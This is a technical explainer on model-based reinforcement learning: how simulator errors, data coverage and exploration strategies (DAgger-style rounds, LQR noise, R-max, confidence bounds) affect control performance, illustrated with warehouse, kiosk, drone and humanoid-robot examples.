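c(π) = the largest value, over all pairs, of d(s, a) / ν(s, a)

Here d is the occupancy distribution of π. If a tenth of the trips in a warehouse log used the ramp, the policy that always takes the ramp has a coefficient of 1/0.1 = 10, while the policy that always takes the corridor has one of about 1.1. With no ramp trips in the log, the ramp policy's coefficient is infinite. If J is the real expected total cost of a policy and the planner solves the simulated problem exactly, then for any comparison policy π′

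J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ½ · [c(π̂) + c(π′)] · M · e

The error e is the average distance between the true and predicted next-state distributions on data from ν. The constant M, which converts prediction error into cost, equals γ/(1 − γ)² times the range of one-step costs.

The coefficient c(π′) is unavoidable, since no method can guarantee matching a policy that spends its time where data are sparse. The batch method's problem is c(π̂), because the operator must choose ν without knowing π̂. Planning tends to make the mismatch worse, since the simulator may badly underestimate costs where ν puts little weight, and the planner then sends the system there. To guard against every policy the planner might pick, the operator often does best with a uniform ν, but the coefficients can then be as large as the number of state-action pairs.

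The remedy, an extension of an imitation-learning method called DAgger, is to collect data in rounds. In each round, half of the new transitions come from ν and half from the policy that is currently best in the simulator. The operator then refits the simulator to everything collected so far and plans again. The new bound no longer contains c(π̂), and a short calculation shows why. The cost gap depends on the average of two prediction errors, one along the current policy πₙ and one along π′. The error along π′ is at most c(π′) times the error on ν. Because c(π′) is never below 1,

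½ · [error on πₙ + c(π′) · error on ν] ≤ c(π′) · ½ · [error on πₙ + error on ν]

Half of the last bracket is the simulator's average error on the data the method collects. Half of those data come from where the planner goes, so the operator no longer has to guess where that will be. The coefficient c(π′) remains because running πₙ doesn't show where π′ would go. The best ν is therefore the occupancy distribution of a nearly optimal policy.

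As the rounds continue, the error approaches the lowest average error that any single simulator in the class can achieve on the collected data. If that error is large, the bound is weak, but the operator can see the problem in the training data and choose a richer class. A batch-trained simulator, by contrast, can fit its training data well and still produce a bad policy. The guarantee covers the best policy found in any round, or one chosen at random from all the rounds. It doesn't count the costs of collecting the data, half of which come from ν.

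The even split matters because a misspecified simulator can't fit all the data exactly, so fitting it trades accuracy in some states for accuracy in others. In the earlier vehicle example, real drag is the square of speed, but the simulator can only model it as a multiple of speed. Suppose demonstrations supply ten measurements at speed 3 and later runs supply 1,000 at speed 1. Least squares then gives a coefficient of about 1.17, because the later data far outweigh the demonstrations, and the simulator predicts a drag of 3.5 at speed 3, where the true drag is 9. With equal numbers of measurements at the two speeds, the coefficient is 2.8 and the prediction at speed 3 is 8.4. The simulator now predicts 2.8 at speed 1, where the true drag is 1, but its estimate of how well the demonstrated behaviour performs is no longer far off.

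### The simulated helicopter

Ross and Bagnell tested this using the helicopter simulator from Abbeel and Ng's work in place of a real system. The helicopter has a 21-dimensional state and four controls. The learner had to fit a linear model of the helicopter's motion and use it to hover despite random forces. In a harder version, the controls took effect one step late, a delay that no model based only on the current state could represent.

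Each method collected 100 transitions per iteration, for 50 iterations without the delay and 100 with it, and the results are averages over 20 repetitions. The data came from one of three exploration distributions: small random deviations from the desired trajectory, an expert controller, or the expert with noise added to its controls. The iterative method did better than the batch method with all three. It always reached good performance given enough iterations, whereas the batch method did so with only one distribution in each version of the task. The iterative method also eventually outperformed the expert. The expert's equations were accurate only near the hover position, and noise and delay kept pushing the helicopter away from it.

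Abbeel and Ng's method, which used the expert only in the first iteration, improved on the initial policy and then reached a plateau. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of further expert data. The same happened in a second task, in which the helicopter circles a point with its nose toward the centre. Each method received 500 transitions per iteration for 100 iterations, and Abbeel and Ng's improved only slightly. These results fit the theory, since a linear model of a helicopter is misspecified and the expert's share of the data shrinks with every iteration. However, the setting was favourable, because the expert was computed from the true dynamics, which a real operator doesn't have, and bad flights did no damage.

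### Linear systems and small random noise

Some systems need neither a teacher nor a well-chosen exploration distribution, because a little random noise in the actions reveals everything that matters. The standard example is linear-quadratic control. The state x and the action u are lists of numbers, such as positions and motor forces, and the next state is

x′ = A·x + B·u + w

where A and B are unknown matrices and w is a random disturbance. The cost of each step is a known quadratic function of x and u. The best policy multiplies the state by a fixed matrix K, so that u = K·x.

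Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, showed that if the estimates of A and B are off by a small amount ε, the policy planned from them costs only about ε² more per step than the best one. The cost curve is flat at its minimum, so a slightly wrong K does very little harm. This makes noise cheap. Suppose the operator adds noise of variance v to the actions for T steps. Leaving out constants, the noise itself costs T·v. The data it produces leave a squared estimation error of about 1/(v·T), which costs 1/v over T steps. The total,

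1/v + T·v

is smallest when v = 1/√T, and it then equals 2√T. Over 10,000 steps the variance is 0.01 and the total is 200, or 0.02 per step. The result requires initial estimates that are already fairly accurate, since a controller planned from bad ones may fail to keep the system stable.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that more sophisticated exploration cannot improve on this rate in general. With m state variables and k action variables, the lowest achievable regret grows as √(k²·m·T), up to logarithmic factors, and exploring with simple noise achieves it.

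A system with one state variable and one action shows why the operator needs noise. Let the cost of a step be x² + 2u². If A and B are both 1, the best policy is u = −0.5x, and the next state is 0.5x plus the disturbance. If A is 1.5 and B is 2, the same policy also gives 0.5x plus the disturbance, so the data look identical. The best policy for this second system is about u = −0.59x, but an operator who always plays −0.5x will never find that out. Disturbances reveal A + B·K without added noise, but they can't separate A from B. With 12 state variables and 4 action variables, the two matrices have 192 entries. Disturbances determine 144 combinations of these entries, and the operator needs noise to determine the other 48.

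These rates depend on two features that most long decision problems lack. First, the matrices A and B are the same in every state, so a small nudge anywhere gives information about the whole system, and no region remains untested. Second, the operator can depart slightly from the best action with little loss of performance, whereas the warehouse robot must either take the ramp or not. In a problem with separate states, the decisive state may lie at the end of a long series of actions the policy doesn't prefer, as in the shortcut maze. The time random noise needs to reach it then grows exponentially with the length of the series.

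Later work has moved part of the way toward general systems. *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control* (2025) extends certainty equivalence to nonlinear systems with unknown parameters, provided that running the best policy reveals those parameters. *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a learner that picks the best of many candidate models and plans as if that model were true, but its method still adds excitation to the actions.

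### When the hidden errors don't affect the policy

In the one-variable example, the operator needed noise because the two systems had different best policies. Now suppose that actions add nothing to the cost, so the cost of a step is just x². The best policy is then u = −(A/B)·x, which cancels the state and leaves only the disturbance in the next one. If A and B are equal, this policy is u = −x. The operator can't tell whether A and B are both 1 or both 2, but u = −x is the best policy either way.

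*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) shows that how fast regret grows depends on the condition in its title. The condition holds if every small change in the system that leaves its behaviour under the best policy unchanged also leaves the best policy unchanged. For systems close to a known reference system, regret can be kept to logarithmic growth if the reference system meets the condition, but it grows as √T otherwise. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) removes the need for a reference system and allows actions that carry no penalty. Its learner starts with a controller that keeps the system stable and adds noise during a warm-up whose length grows with log T. It then always uses the best policy for its current estimates, without added noise, and its expected regret grows only as (log T)².

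They illustrated the condition with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They gave one learner the pole's length, which determines how a push divides between moving the cart and tilting the pole, but not the strength of the push. Over 700,000 steps and 100 repetitions, its regret was consistent with the slow rate. Regret grew visibly faster for a learner that wasn't given the length. Knowing the pole's length, which is easy to measure, can therefore replace continual exploration.

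The operator usually can't verify the condition beforehand, because it concerns the unknown true system. A system that barely meets the condition is also not much easier than one that fails it. Vignola and colleagues describe a family of systems in which the best policy uses smaller and smaller actions as one parameter approaches zero, so its data contain less and less information about that parameter. Every system with a nonzero parameter satisfies the condition, yet for any method and any sufficiently long T, some member of the family causes regret of order √T.

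### Working out what other actions would have earned

A shop that knows how many units customers wanted yesterday can work out the profit it would have made from any order. If demand was 7, an order of 5 would have sold 5 units, and an order of 10 would have sold 7 and left 3 unsold. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, study problems like this, where an outside process, such as demand or prices, evolves independently of the operator's actions. The operator observes this process and knows how it, the state and the action determine the next state and the reward, so the only unknown is how the process evolves.

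Every policy then collects equally good data about the outside process, which is the only thing that needs learning. After K runs of H steps, the regret of a planner that never explores is at most of order H²·n·√K, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of states of the outside process. The bound doesn't depend on the number of stock levels or order sizes. In a synthetic test with five system states, five outside states and three actions, this planner had lower regret over 250 runs than a version that favoured uncertain options. The second version's extra exploration brought no useful information and lowered its reward.

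However, Liang and colleagues also prove that if either the transition rule or the reward function is unknown, every method that never explores has regret that grows in proportion to time on at least one problem. Retail data often violate the earlier result's assumptions in a simpler way, because they omit any demand that remains after a shop sells out, as with the vending machines that Parikh and colleagues simulated.

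### A general test for greedy learning

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows exactly when greedy learning is enough for a learner that chooses repeatedly among a finite set of actions and knows a finite list of candidate reward functions, one of which is true. At each step, the greedy learner finds the candidate that best fits its data and takes that candidate's best action. A *decoy* is a false candidate whose best action is in fact inferior but whose prediction of that action's reward is correct, so the data the learner collects by following it agree with its predictions. If the list contains no decoy, the learner's regret grows only logarithmically. If it contains one, a learner that starts with a single sample of each action has a positive probability of repeating the inferior action forever.

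In the warehouse with three candidate models, the model that gives the ramp a 25 percent success rate is a decoy, because it recommends the corridor and correctly predicts the corridor's success rate. If an engineer could rule out this model, both remaining models would recommend the ramp, and greedy learning would succeed. Greedy learning would also succeed if the operator knew that the two routes' average rewards add up to 18 points, since the corridor's average of 8 would then imply an average of 10 for the ramp.

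Such helpful knowledge is uncommon. Slivkins and colleagues find decoys in almost all problems where the reward is a linear or polynomial function of the action, or where the operator knows only that similar actions have similar rewards. Greedy learning does better when each decision comes with fresh information, such as the characteristics of a new customer, and the reward depends linearly on that information. If customers vary enough, the learner tries different actions because different ones look best for different customers. The analysis extends to tasks with many steps. It shows only that the probability of getting stuck is above zero. This probability can be very small, so a greedy learner may do well in most deployments even when a decoy exists.

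## When data from visited states correct the simulator elsewhere

Many simulators have built-in connections like the warehouse's known total of 18 points, which lets corridor trips correct the ramp's value. A simulator with a separate entry for each state-action pair has no such connections, so its unvisited entries never change (the lock-in that Parikh and colleagues prove). A physics engine computes all its predictions from the same masses and friction coefficients, and a demand model may use one estimate of customer numbers for every order size. Recalibrating a shared parameter changes every prediction that depends on it, including those for states the system has never reached.

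Suppose wheel friction, f, slows the robot on both the corridor and the ramp. An engineer knows that a corridor trip earns 12 − 2f points on average and a ramp trip 20 − 5f. The simulator starts with f at 3, so it values the corridor at 6 and the ramp at 5, and the robot takes the corridor. Its trips average 8 points, so f must be 2. The refitted simulator correctly values the ramp at 10, and the robot switches to a route it has never tried. The correction works only because the engineer knew both formulas. If the ramp's reward also depended on how fast a gate at the top opens, corridor trips would give no information about the gate, and the ramp's value would stay uncertain.

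### A rank condition for unvisited rewards

Parikh and colleagues give an exact condition for one family of simulators. An unrecorded variable takes one of K values, called regimes. The operator knows the average reward of every state-action pair in each regime, but not each regime's share, meaning how often it occurs. The shares are the same in every observed state. A pair's overall average reward is the average of its rewards in the different regimes, weighted by the regimes' shares, so a change in the shares affects visited and unvisited pairs together.

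Suppose a kiosk has quiet, normal and busy days. Takings vary too much for the owner to tell from one day's total which kind of day it was, so the owner uses long-run averages. The owner opens one counter on weekdays and two at weekends, and has never tried the other options in the table.

| Option | Quiet day | Normal day | Busy day | Average if shares are 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | Average if shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
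|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Two counters | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Evening opening | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| One counter and a subtenant | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Terrace | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4.4 | 4.8 |

The owner observes averages of 2 and 4. Both sets of shares in the table fit these figures, and so does any other set with as many quiet days as busy ones. The weekend average gives no information beyond the weekday average, because two counters earn twice as much as one on every kind of day. Evening opening could therefore be worth anything from 0 to 4.5 points. But the subtenant always adds 2 points to the takings of one counter, so that option must average 4.

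Parikh and colleagues turn this reasoning into a test in their Theorem 4. The test uses an array with a row of K rewards for each visited pair, plus a row of K ones because the shares add up to one. The array's rank is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. If the rank is K, the visited averages determine the shares, and therefore the average reward at every pair. If the rank is lower, the visited averages determine an unvisited pair's average reward, whatever the true shares, only when that pair's row is a linear combination of the array's rows.

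The kiosk's rows, (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (1, 1, 1), have rank 2, but the theorem requires rank 3. The subtenant's row, (3, 4, 5), is (1, 2, 3) plus twice (1, 1, 1), but no combination of the kiosk's rows gives (0, 0, 9). If the kiosk ran a terrace at weekends instead of two counters, the row (1, 4, 9) would replace (2, 4, 6) and raise the rank to 3. If the weekend average were then 4.4, the owner would know that evening opening is worth 1.8 without having tried it.

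The condition also separates two kinds of hidden drift. A drift is a change in the shares after calibration, and Parikh and colleagues call it hidden if it makes an action best in a state where the deployed policy doesn't take that action. A hidden drift is *visible* if the on-policy data still determine the new best action, and *invisible* if they don't. Suppose the only choice on weekdays is between one counter and evening opening, and the shares move from 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.4. Evening opening becomes the better choice. With two counters at weekends, both recorded averages stay the same, so the drift is invisible and the owner loses 1.6 points every weekday. With the terrace, the weekend average rises from 4.4 to 4.8, and recalibration leads the owner to open in the evening.

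The owner doesn't always need the exact shares. If one counter earned 5 points on average, evening opening would be worse under every set of shares that fits the records. Parikh and colleagues prove that a trial has no benefit in such a case, provided the shares have stopped changing.

When several sets of shares fit the data, recalibration can pick the wrong one. Parikh and colleagues pick the set closest to the simulator's original shares. Suppose those were 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, which put evening opening at 1.8 points. The closest set that fits averages of 2 and 4 is 0.4, 0.2, 0.4, so the refitted simulator puts evening opening at 3.6. If the true shares are 0.2, 0.6, 0.2, the original 1.8 was right and recalibration has doubled it, although the data are accurate and the simulator has the right form. The owner will discover this error because the high estimate will lead them to try evening opening,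 but an estimate that was too low would go uncorrected.

The theorem assumes exact averages, but a real record is finite and gives only estimates. If two counters earned 6.1 points on busy days instead of 6, the rank would be 3 and the condition would hold. But the estimated share of busy days would be ten times the difference between the weekend average and twice the weekday average. An error of 0.02 points in the weekend average would change the estimate for evening opening by 1.8 points. With the terrace, the same error would change it by only 0.09. A reliable estimate therefore requires visited pairs that differ substantially in how they respond to the unknowns.

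### Fitting physical parameters to real runs

Robotics teams have relied for years on simulator parameters that are shared across states. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (Chebotar, Handa and colleagues, 2018) introduced SimOpt, an iterative method that keeps a probability distribution over a simulator's physical parameters.

1. Train a policy in simulators whose parameters come from the current distribution.
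2. Run the policy three times on the real robot.
3. Run the same policy in simulators with many different parameter settings, and shift the distribution toward the settings that best reproduce the real runs.

Each shift is limited in size, because the policy may not work under parameters far from those it trained on.

In one task, a robot arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole. After two rounds of updates, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. In the other, a different arm had to open a cabinet drawer, and after one update it succeeded in all 20. Each test repeated the task that had supplied its data, so the results show that the simulator had become accurate enough along those motions, but not that its parameters were right for other motions.

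In the distribution fitted for the peg task, the joints' compliance (how far they give under load) was correlated with their damping (how strongly they resist motion). Chebotar and colleagues explain that extra damping can compensate for too much compliance, so different pairs of values produce similar swings. This resembles the kiosk's problem with quiet and busy days. It is a reason for caution, because the same pairs could give different predictions for a slow push against a wall, where damping hardly matters. An operator could choose real motions to separate such parameters, but SimOpt just runs the policy it has trained.

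### Learned corrections to the dynamics

Tuning parameters can't correct an effect that the simulator's equations omit. The Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, has a mechanical linkage in its ankles that is hard to model in the usual way. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, kept the physics engine and trained a neural network to adjust the commands it receives:

next state = simulator(s, a + Δ(s, a))

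To train the correction Δ, they replayed recorded runs in the simulator and rewarded the network for bringing the simulated states closer to the recorded ones. For instance, if the simulated motors are too strong, the network learns to weaken the leg commands. They then trained the policy further in the corrected simulator and deployed it on the robot without the correction.

The first comparison of methods used a second simulator in place of the real robot. After one second of replay, the average error in body position was 81 mm without correction. Fitting masses, the centre of mass and motor gains reduced it only to 78 mm. A network that directly corrected the predicted next state reduced it to 68 mm, and ASAP, which adjusts the commands instead, reduced it to 38 mm. The state-correcting network overfitted, and its errors grew as each prediction fed into the next. ASAP's adjusted commands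 still pass through the physics engine's equations of motion, which probably helps in unfamiliar states.

Real data were much harder to get. The researchers estimated that correcting all 23 joints would take more than 400 recorded motion clips, but the motors overheated and two robots broke. They settled for 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints. The average position error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm on a kick that was among the recorded motions, and from 159 to 112 mm on the "Silencer", a basketball celebration that was not. The correction carried over to the Silencer, but that is a single motion. It also involves balancing on one leg, as did one of the five recorded tasks, so the robot may not have moved far outside the states in the data.

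A later system suggests that such corrections can be specific to a type of motion. In *From Experts to a Generalist*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted human motions into six clusters, such as jumping and standing, and collected over a hundred real trajectories in total. They report that a separate correction for each cluster fits much better than one correction for all of them. This may be because a network that takes the whole body's state as input learns patterns that hold only for the motions it has seen. A small network may also lack the capacity to represent every cluster.

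In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far that a correction can work outside the motions it was fitted on. Their networks correct motors rather than whole-body motions. Each network's only input is a single joint's position errors and velocities over the last 60 milliseconds, and joints with identical motors share one network. They fitted the networks to 6.5 minutes of a G1 walking, varying its step frequency and how high it lifted its feet. They then used the corrected simulator to train policies for running, jumping and controlling force, which they tested on the real robot.

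The new running policy used 20 percent less torque than one trained without the correction, at similar speeds. At a commanded 3 metres per second, the uncorrected policy overheated the motors within seconds, while the corrected one kept running. Errors in applying a commanded force fell by 43 percent. After both jumping policies were trained further to jump higher, the uncorrected one failed on landing and the corrected one landed stably. The uncorrected policies also trained with randomised robot parameters, which can make a policy more cautious and may explain part of the difference. However, the simulator's error in total commanded torque also fell by 69 percent on recordings of real running that the networks had not trained on.

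A running robot reaches body positions and speeds that walking never produces, so walking data miss most of its states. The inputs to a motor's network overlap much more, since a knee motor can have similar position errors and velocities in walking and running. How well a shared correction works depends on how well the data cover its inputs. In a further test between simulators, adding five minutes of running data to five minutes of walking data helped little.

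A correction carries over to unvisited states only if it represents the right cause. In Fey and colleagues' simulator, raising the robot by 2 mm reduces the force on its feet by about half. If a replay starts with the feet slightly too high, the network learns to compensate for the missing force by changing the motor commands in ways that are wrong in other states. To prevent this, Fey and colleagues estimated the foot position that would reproduce the real contact forces. In the test between simulators, this raised the share of runs in which the policy kept the robot upright for 20 seconds from 49.8 to 96.7 percent. Their networks still don't capture interactions between motors or the effects of motor temperature, which changes too slowly to show up in a few minutes of walking.

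Hidden variables also limit how well real-world data can correct a simulator. *World Translation* (Yao, Chang and Chen, 2026) tested predictions for a simulated humanoid walking over uneven blocks that it couldn't sense. Its next movement depended on when a foot hit a block, which couldn't be predicted from earlier sensor readings. In tasks of this kind, a correction based on recent readings did little better than a network that used only the current ones. The paper's method takes the missing information from the simulator, which contains the blocks' positions, and translates it into a prediction for the target system. On the blocks, its error was 0.035, compared with 0.119 for the network that used only current readings. The method can't recover a factor that exists only in the real world, such as a load that the simulator omits.

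### A straight line fitted to a curve

Shared parameters can also spread errors. In the earlier drag example, the simulator's equation had the wrong form, and refitting it mostly to data from one speed made its prediction at another speed worse. Such refitting can turn a good decision into a bad one.

Suppose a drone company surveys square fields and charges by area, so a field with sides of length x earns x² points. Its simulator can only represent the reward as a straight line, a + b · x. The table compares two such lines. The first, 6x − 7, is the best fit to one test flight at each of five sizes, and the second, 5x − 6, fits sizes 2 and 3 alone.

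| Length of side | Real reward | Line fitted to all five sizes | Line fitted to sizes 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 11 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 17 | 14 |
| 5 | 25 | 23 | 19 |

The company starts with the first line, which is never off by more than 2 points. It then surveys a thousand fields, half of size 2 and half of size 3, and refits the simulator to all its data. The five test flights now have very little weight in the fit, so the new line is close to 5x − 6. It is almost exact for the fields the company surveyed, but its error at size 5 has grown from 2 points to about 6.

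A customer now offers a field of size 5, which would need extra batteries costing 20 points. The job would actually earn a profit of 5. The old line predicts a profit of 3 and the new one predicts a loss of about 1, so the company turns the job down. It would have made the right decision before this routine recalibration, even though the new data were accurate. The new pessimistic error will persist because the company will turn down similar jobs too. The company could have noticed the problem by checking the new line against its old test flights before using it.

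Spreading the data evenly can make the simulator less accurate at some sizes. Suppose surveying a field of size 3 costs 10 points in wages. The real result is a loss of 1 point, which the narrow line predicts correctly, but the wide line predicts a profit of 1. More test flights spread evenly over the five sizes won't change this, because 6x − 7 is already the best line for such data. A company that only has customers with fields of sizes 2 and 3 should use the narrow line, while one that expects bigger fields needs the wide line or, better, a simulator that can represent a curve.

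Ross and Bagnell's bound for the batch method implies the same for larger problems. Even with unlimited data, the bound still includes the smallest average error that any simulator in the class can achieve on the training distribution. When the data are spread over all state-action pairs, the average error can be small overall but large on the pairs the policy visits.

### Prediction accuracy and control performance

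A large neural network can represent a curve, but its data and training time are still limited, so it can show both of these effects. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) examined them in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure run. They trained 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, then compared the likelihood each model assigned to recorded transitions with the reward a planner earned using it. On transitions from expert runs, the planner tended to earn more with more accurate models, though with a lot of scatter. On transitions from across the whole state space, accuracy and reward had no clear relationship.

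They also tested how training on one kind of data affected accuracy on another in the pole task. When a network trained on transitions from the planner's own runs, its error on a grid of states covering the whole space rose rapidly. When it trained on the grid instead, its error on the planner's runs eventually began to rise, and the planner's reward fell some time later. The first result corresponds to the drone company's narrow line and the second to its wide one.

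Small errors in the wrong place can ruin a plan. Lambert and colleagues took a model with which the planner earned 176 points and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. They found a version with which the planner earned only 98 points, even though its likelihood on transitions from the planner's runs was slightly better. An operator therefore can't rule out such a model by checking its average accuracy, even on visited states. Since the researchers were looking for a bad model, their result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces one.

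One response is to train the model and the policy on a single objective, rather than training the model for accuracy alone. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) do this in *Mismatched No More*, where the objective is a lower bound on the expected reward. An algorithm loosely based on this bound performed about as well as earlier model-based methods, and better on some tasks where exploration is hard.

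Lambert and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, giving transitions less weight in training the further they lay from the best trajectory. This improved performance on the pole task when data were scarce, though results became more variable with larger datasets. Concentrating the data too tightly hurt performance, because the planner's random deviations took the cart into states the model hadn't learned. The operator must also know the best trajectory in advance, which is often what the simulator is supposed to find. If the operator uses the current policy's trajectory instead, the weights favour the states that already have the most data.

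*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that overfitting a world model to on-policy data is tolerable for a single task, but that correcting the overfitting becomes critical when the environment changes. The agent then needs accurate predictions in the states a new policy visits, where the old policy may have collected almost no data.

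## Exploration policies that seek out poorly modelled states

When neither demonstrations nor shared parameters supply the missing data, the operator has to send the system into the states that the simulator models badly. The simplest way is to add random noise to the actions. This is enough in linear systems, but it rarely reaches states that take a long series of actions to get to.

### Random actions in a long chain

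Imagine a chain of 20 states with two actions in each. One action moves the system to the next state, and the other sends it back to the start. The only reward comes from taking the right action in the last state. With A actions per state and H states, a random attempt succeeds with probability

A⁻ᴴ = 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1,050,000

so random actions need about a million attempts on average, and each extra state doubles that number.

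A planner can instead record where each action led, return to the furthest state it has reached, and try a new action there. The chain contains only 20 wrong actions, and each can spoil at most one attempt, so the planner collects the reward by the 21st attempt. In general, it needs at most H·(A − 1) + 1 attempts. It needs fewer than a random explorer because it uses the part of the simulator it has already learned to return to the furthest state, while a random explorer has to find the whole path again every time.

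Most practical systems mix the two by usually taking the action that looks best and occasionally taking a random one. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* proves that, on chains of the same kind, with probability at least one half, the exploration this mixture needs grows exponentially with the number of states.

### Known and unknown states

In the chain, trying an action once reveals everything about it. If outcomes vary by chance, the learner also needs a rule for when it has tried an action often enough. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) provides one in its algorithm E³, short for Explicit Explore or Exploit. E³ counts a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough for accurate estimates.

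1. In an unknown state, take the action with the fewest tries so far.
2. On reaching a known state, build a partial simulator that contains only the known states. A single dead end with no reward stands for everything else.
3. Compute two plans in this simulator, one with the highest reward and one with the highest probability of leaving the known states.
4. Follow the first plan if its value is close to the best possible. Otherwise follow the second.

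The proof shows that at least one of the plans is always useful. The best policy's expected reward is the sum of what it earns on runs that stay among known states and what it earns on runs that leave them. If no plan inside the known states comes within α of the best policy, the runs that leave must contribute at least α. If G is the most any run can earn, the best policy must leave with probability at least α/G, and the second plan leaves at least as often. In a 100-step task with at most 1 point per step, a shortfall of 5 points means that the second plan reaches an unknown state in at least 5 percent of runs. Each arrival adds a visit to an unknown state, and a state becomes known after a limited number of visits, so exploration ends after a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states, the horizon and the required accuracy.

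Step 4 requires the operator to know the value of the best policy, although Kearns and Singh later remove this requirement. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) avoids it by merging the two plans. Its simulator assumes that trying any unknown state-action pair earns the maximum possible reward at every step from then on, and the learner follows the best plan in this simulator. This turns the earlier check for regret from unvisited pairs into an exploration policy, because whenever the check fails, the learner next runs the plan that made it fail.

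The three differences that make up regret show why this works. An optimistic simulator hardly ever underestimates the value of the best policy, so the regret can't be much larger than its overestimate of the deployed policy's value. By the simulation lemma, a large overestimate means that the deployed policy often reaches state-action pairs for which the simulator lacks data. The deployed policy is therefore either nearly the best or often collecting the missing data. In the warehouse, where a trip can earn at most 20 points, R-max assigns the untested ramp a value of 20. The robot takes the ramp until it has enough data to value it at 10, and then keeps using it.

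For the guarantee to hold, the operator must know the maximum reward, and the learner must be able to return to a state often enough to compare the actions there. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their result most relevant to systems in which every state can be reached from every other, which is not the case for a robot that falls off the ramp. With 10 states, 10 steps, rewards of at most 1 point and an error setting of 0.1 points per step, their formula requires 64 billion tries of each action in each state. Anyone who uses R-max in practice has to pick a far smaller threshold and give up the guarantee. Rao and Whiteson add that R-max performs poorly in practice because its early choices within each state are random.

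### Correcting the bias toward pessimistic models

E³ and R-max keep separate estimates for each state. The controllers that Borkar and Varaiya studied choose among complete models instead, and they can settle on a model that understates the best attainable reward but never on one that overstates it. Kumar and Becker's remedy of 1982 pushes the estimate in the other direction. In the form that *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* sets out, the controller picks the parameter value θ with the highest score, where

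score(θ) = log-likelihood(θ) + w(t) · J\*(θ)

J\*(θ) is the best long-run average reward that any policy could earn if θ were true. The weight w(t) has to grow without limit, but more slowly than the number of steps t, so that the data still outweigh it wherever they are plentiful and the final estimate predicts the deployed policy's results correctly. Because w(t) grows without limit, the final estimate can't understate the best attainable reward, and it can't overstate that reward either, by Borkar and Varaiya's argument. The deployed policy must therefore be the best one.

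The warehouse with three candidate models shows why the weight must keep growing. The models give the ramp success rates of 25, 50 and 75 percent, so the best attainable rewards under them are 8, 10 and 15 points. Without the extra term, a controller that started with the 75 percent model abandoned the ramp for good if its first trip failed. With a weight of 1, it would stay on the ramp after six failures in a row at the start, but a seventh would send it to the corridor, where it would remain forever if the weight were fixed. Because the weight grows while the evidence about the ramp stays the same, the weight eventually passes 1.1. The 75 percent model then has the highest score again, and the robot goes back to the ramp.

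The same paper proves that the method's regret grows only as the logarithm of time, and in its simulations the method had lower regret than a leading confidence-bound method and posterior sampling. However, the proof assumes that every policy reaches every state within a finite average time, so it covers actions the policy never tries but not states it never reaches. The weight in the proof also depends on the gap between the best and second-best policies, which an operator seldom knows.

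Computing J\*(θ) for every candidate is impossible in a large neural network. *Optimistic World Models* replaces this computation with an extra training loss. The world model generates imaginary runs, and the loss raises the probability of transitions that led to more reward than expected. The paper adds the loss to DreamerV3, a widely used world-model agent, and changes nothing else. On Atari100K, a set of video games with a small limit on play, the mean score over ten repetitions rose from 97 to 153 percent of human level, though a few games with very high scores can dominate such a mean. The gains were large in several games where rewards are rare. In Private Eye, the optimistic agent scored almost twice as much as DreamerV3 after 40 million steps, but in Montezuma's Revenge, which is known for needing long exploration, both reached the same score. The loss acts on transitions that the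 model already generates, so it probably helps little when the model assigns the crucial transition a probability near zero.

### Confidence bounds and posterior sampling

R-max gives a state-action pair the maximum value until it has been tried a fixed number of times, then treats its estimate as exact. Confidence-bound methods make this change gradually. The learner keeps every model that fits the data to within a margin, which shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tries, and follows the policy with the highest value in any of those models.

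Suppose the warehouse robot uses Hoeffding's inequality to set the margin. After 1,000 trips, the corridor's upper bound is 8.86 points. If the first 16 ramp trips average only 5 points through bad luck, the ramp's upper bound is still 11.8, so the robot keeps using the ramp and the average can recover. If the ramp really is worth 5 points, its upper bound drops below the corridor's after about 50 trips. Full versions of the method also widen the margins slowly over time, so the robot occasionally retests a route it has given up.

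*PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) analyses a method of this type, assuming that each action has at most two possible next states. It gives an upper bound on the number of steps at which the learner isn't near-optimal, which matches, up to logarithmic factors, a lower bound that applies to every method. A cleverer exploration rule therefore can't do much better in the worst case unless the operator knows more about the system.

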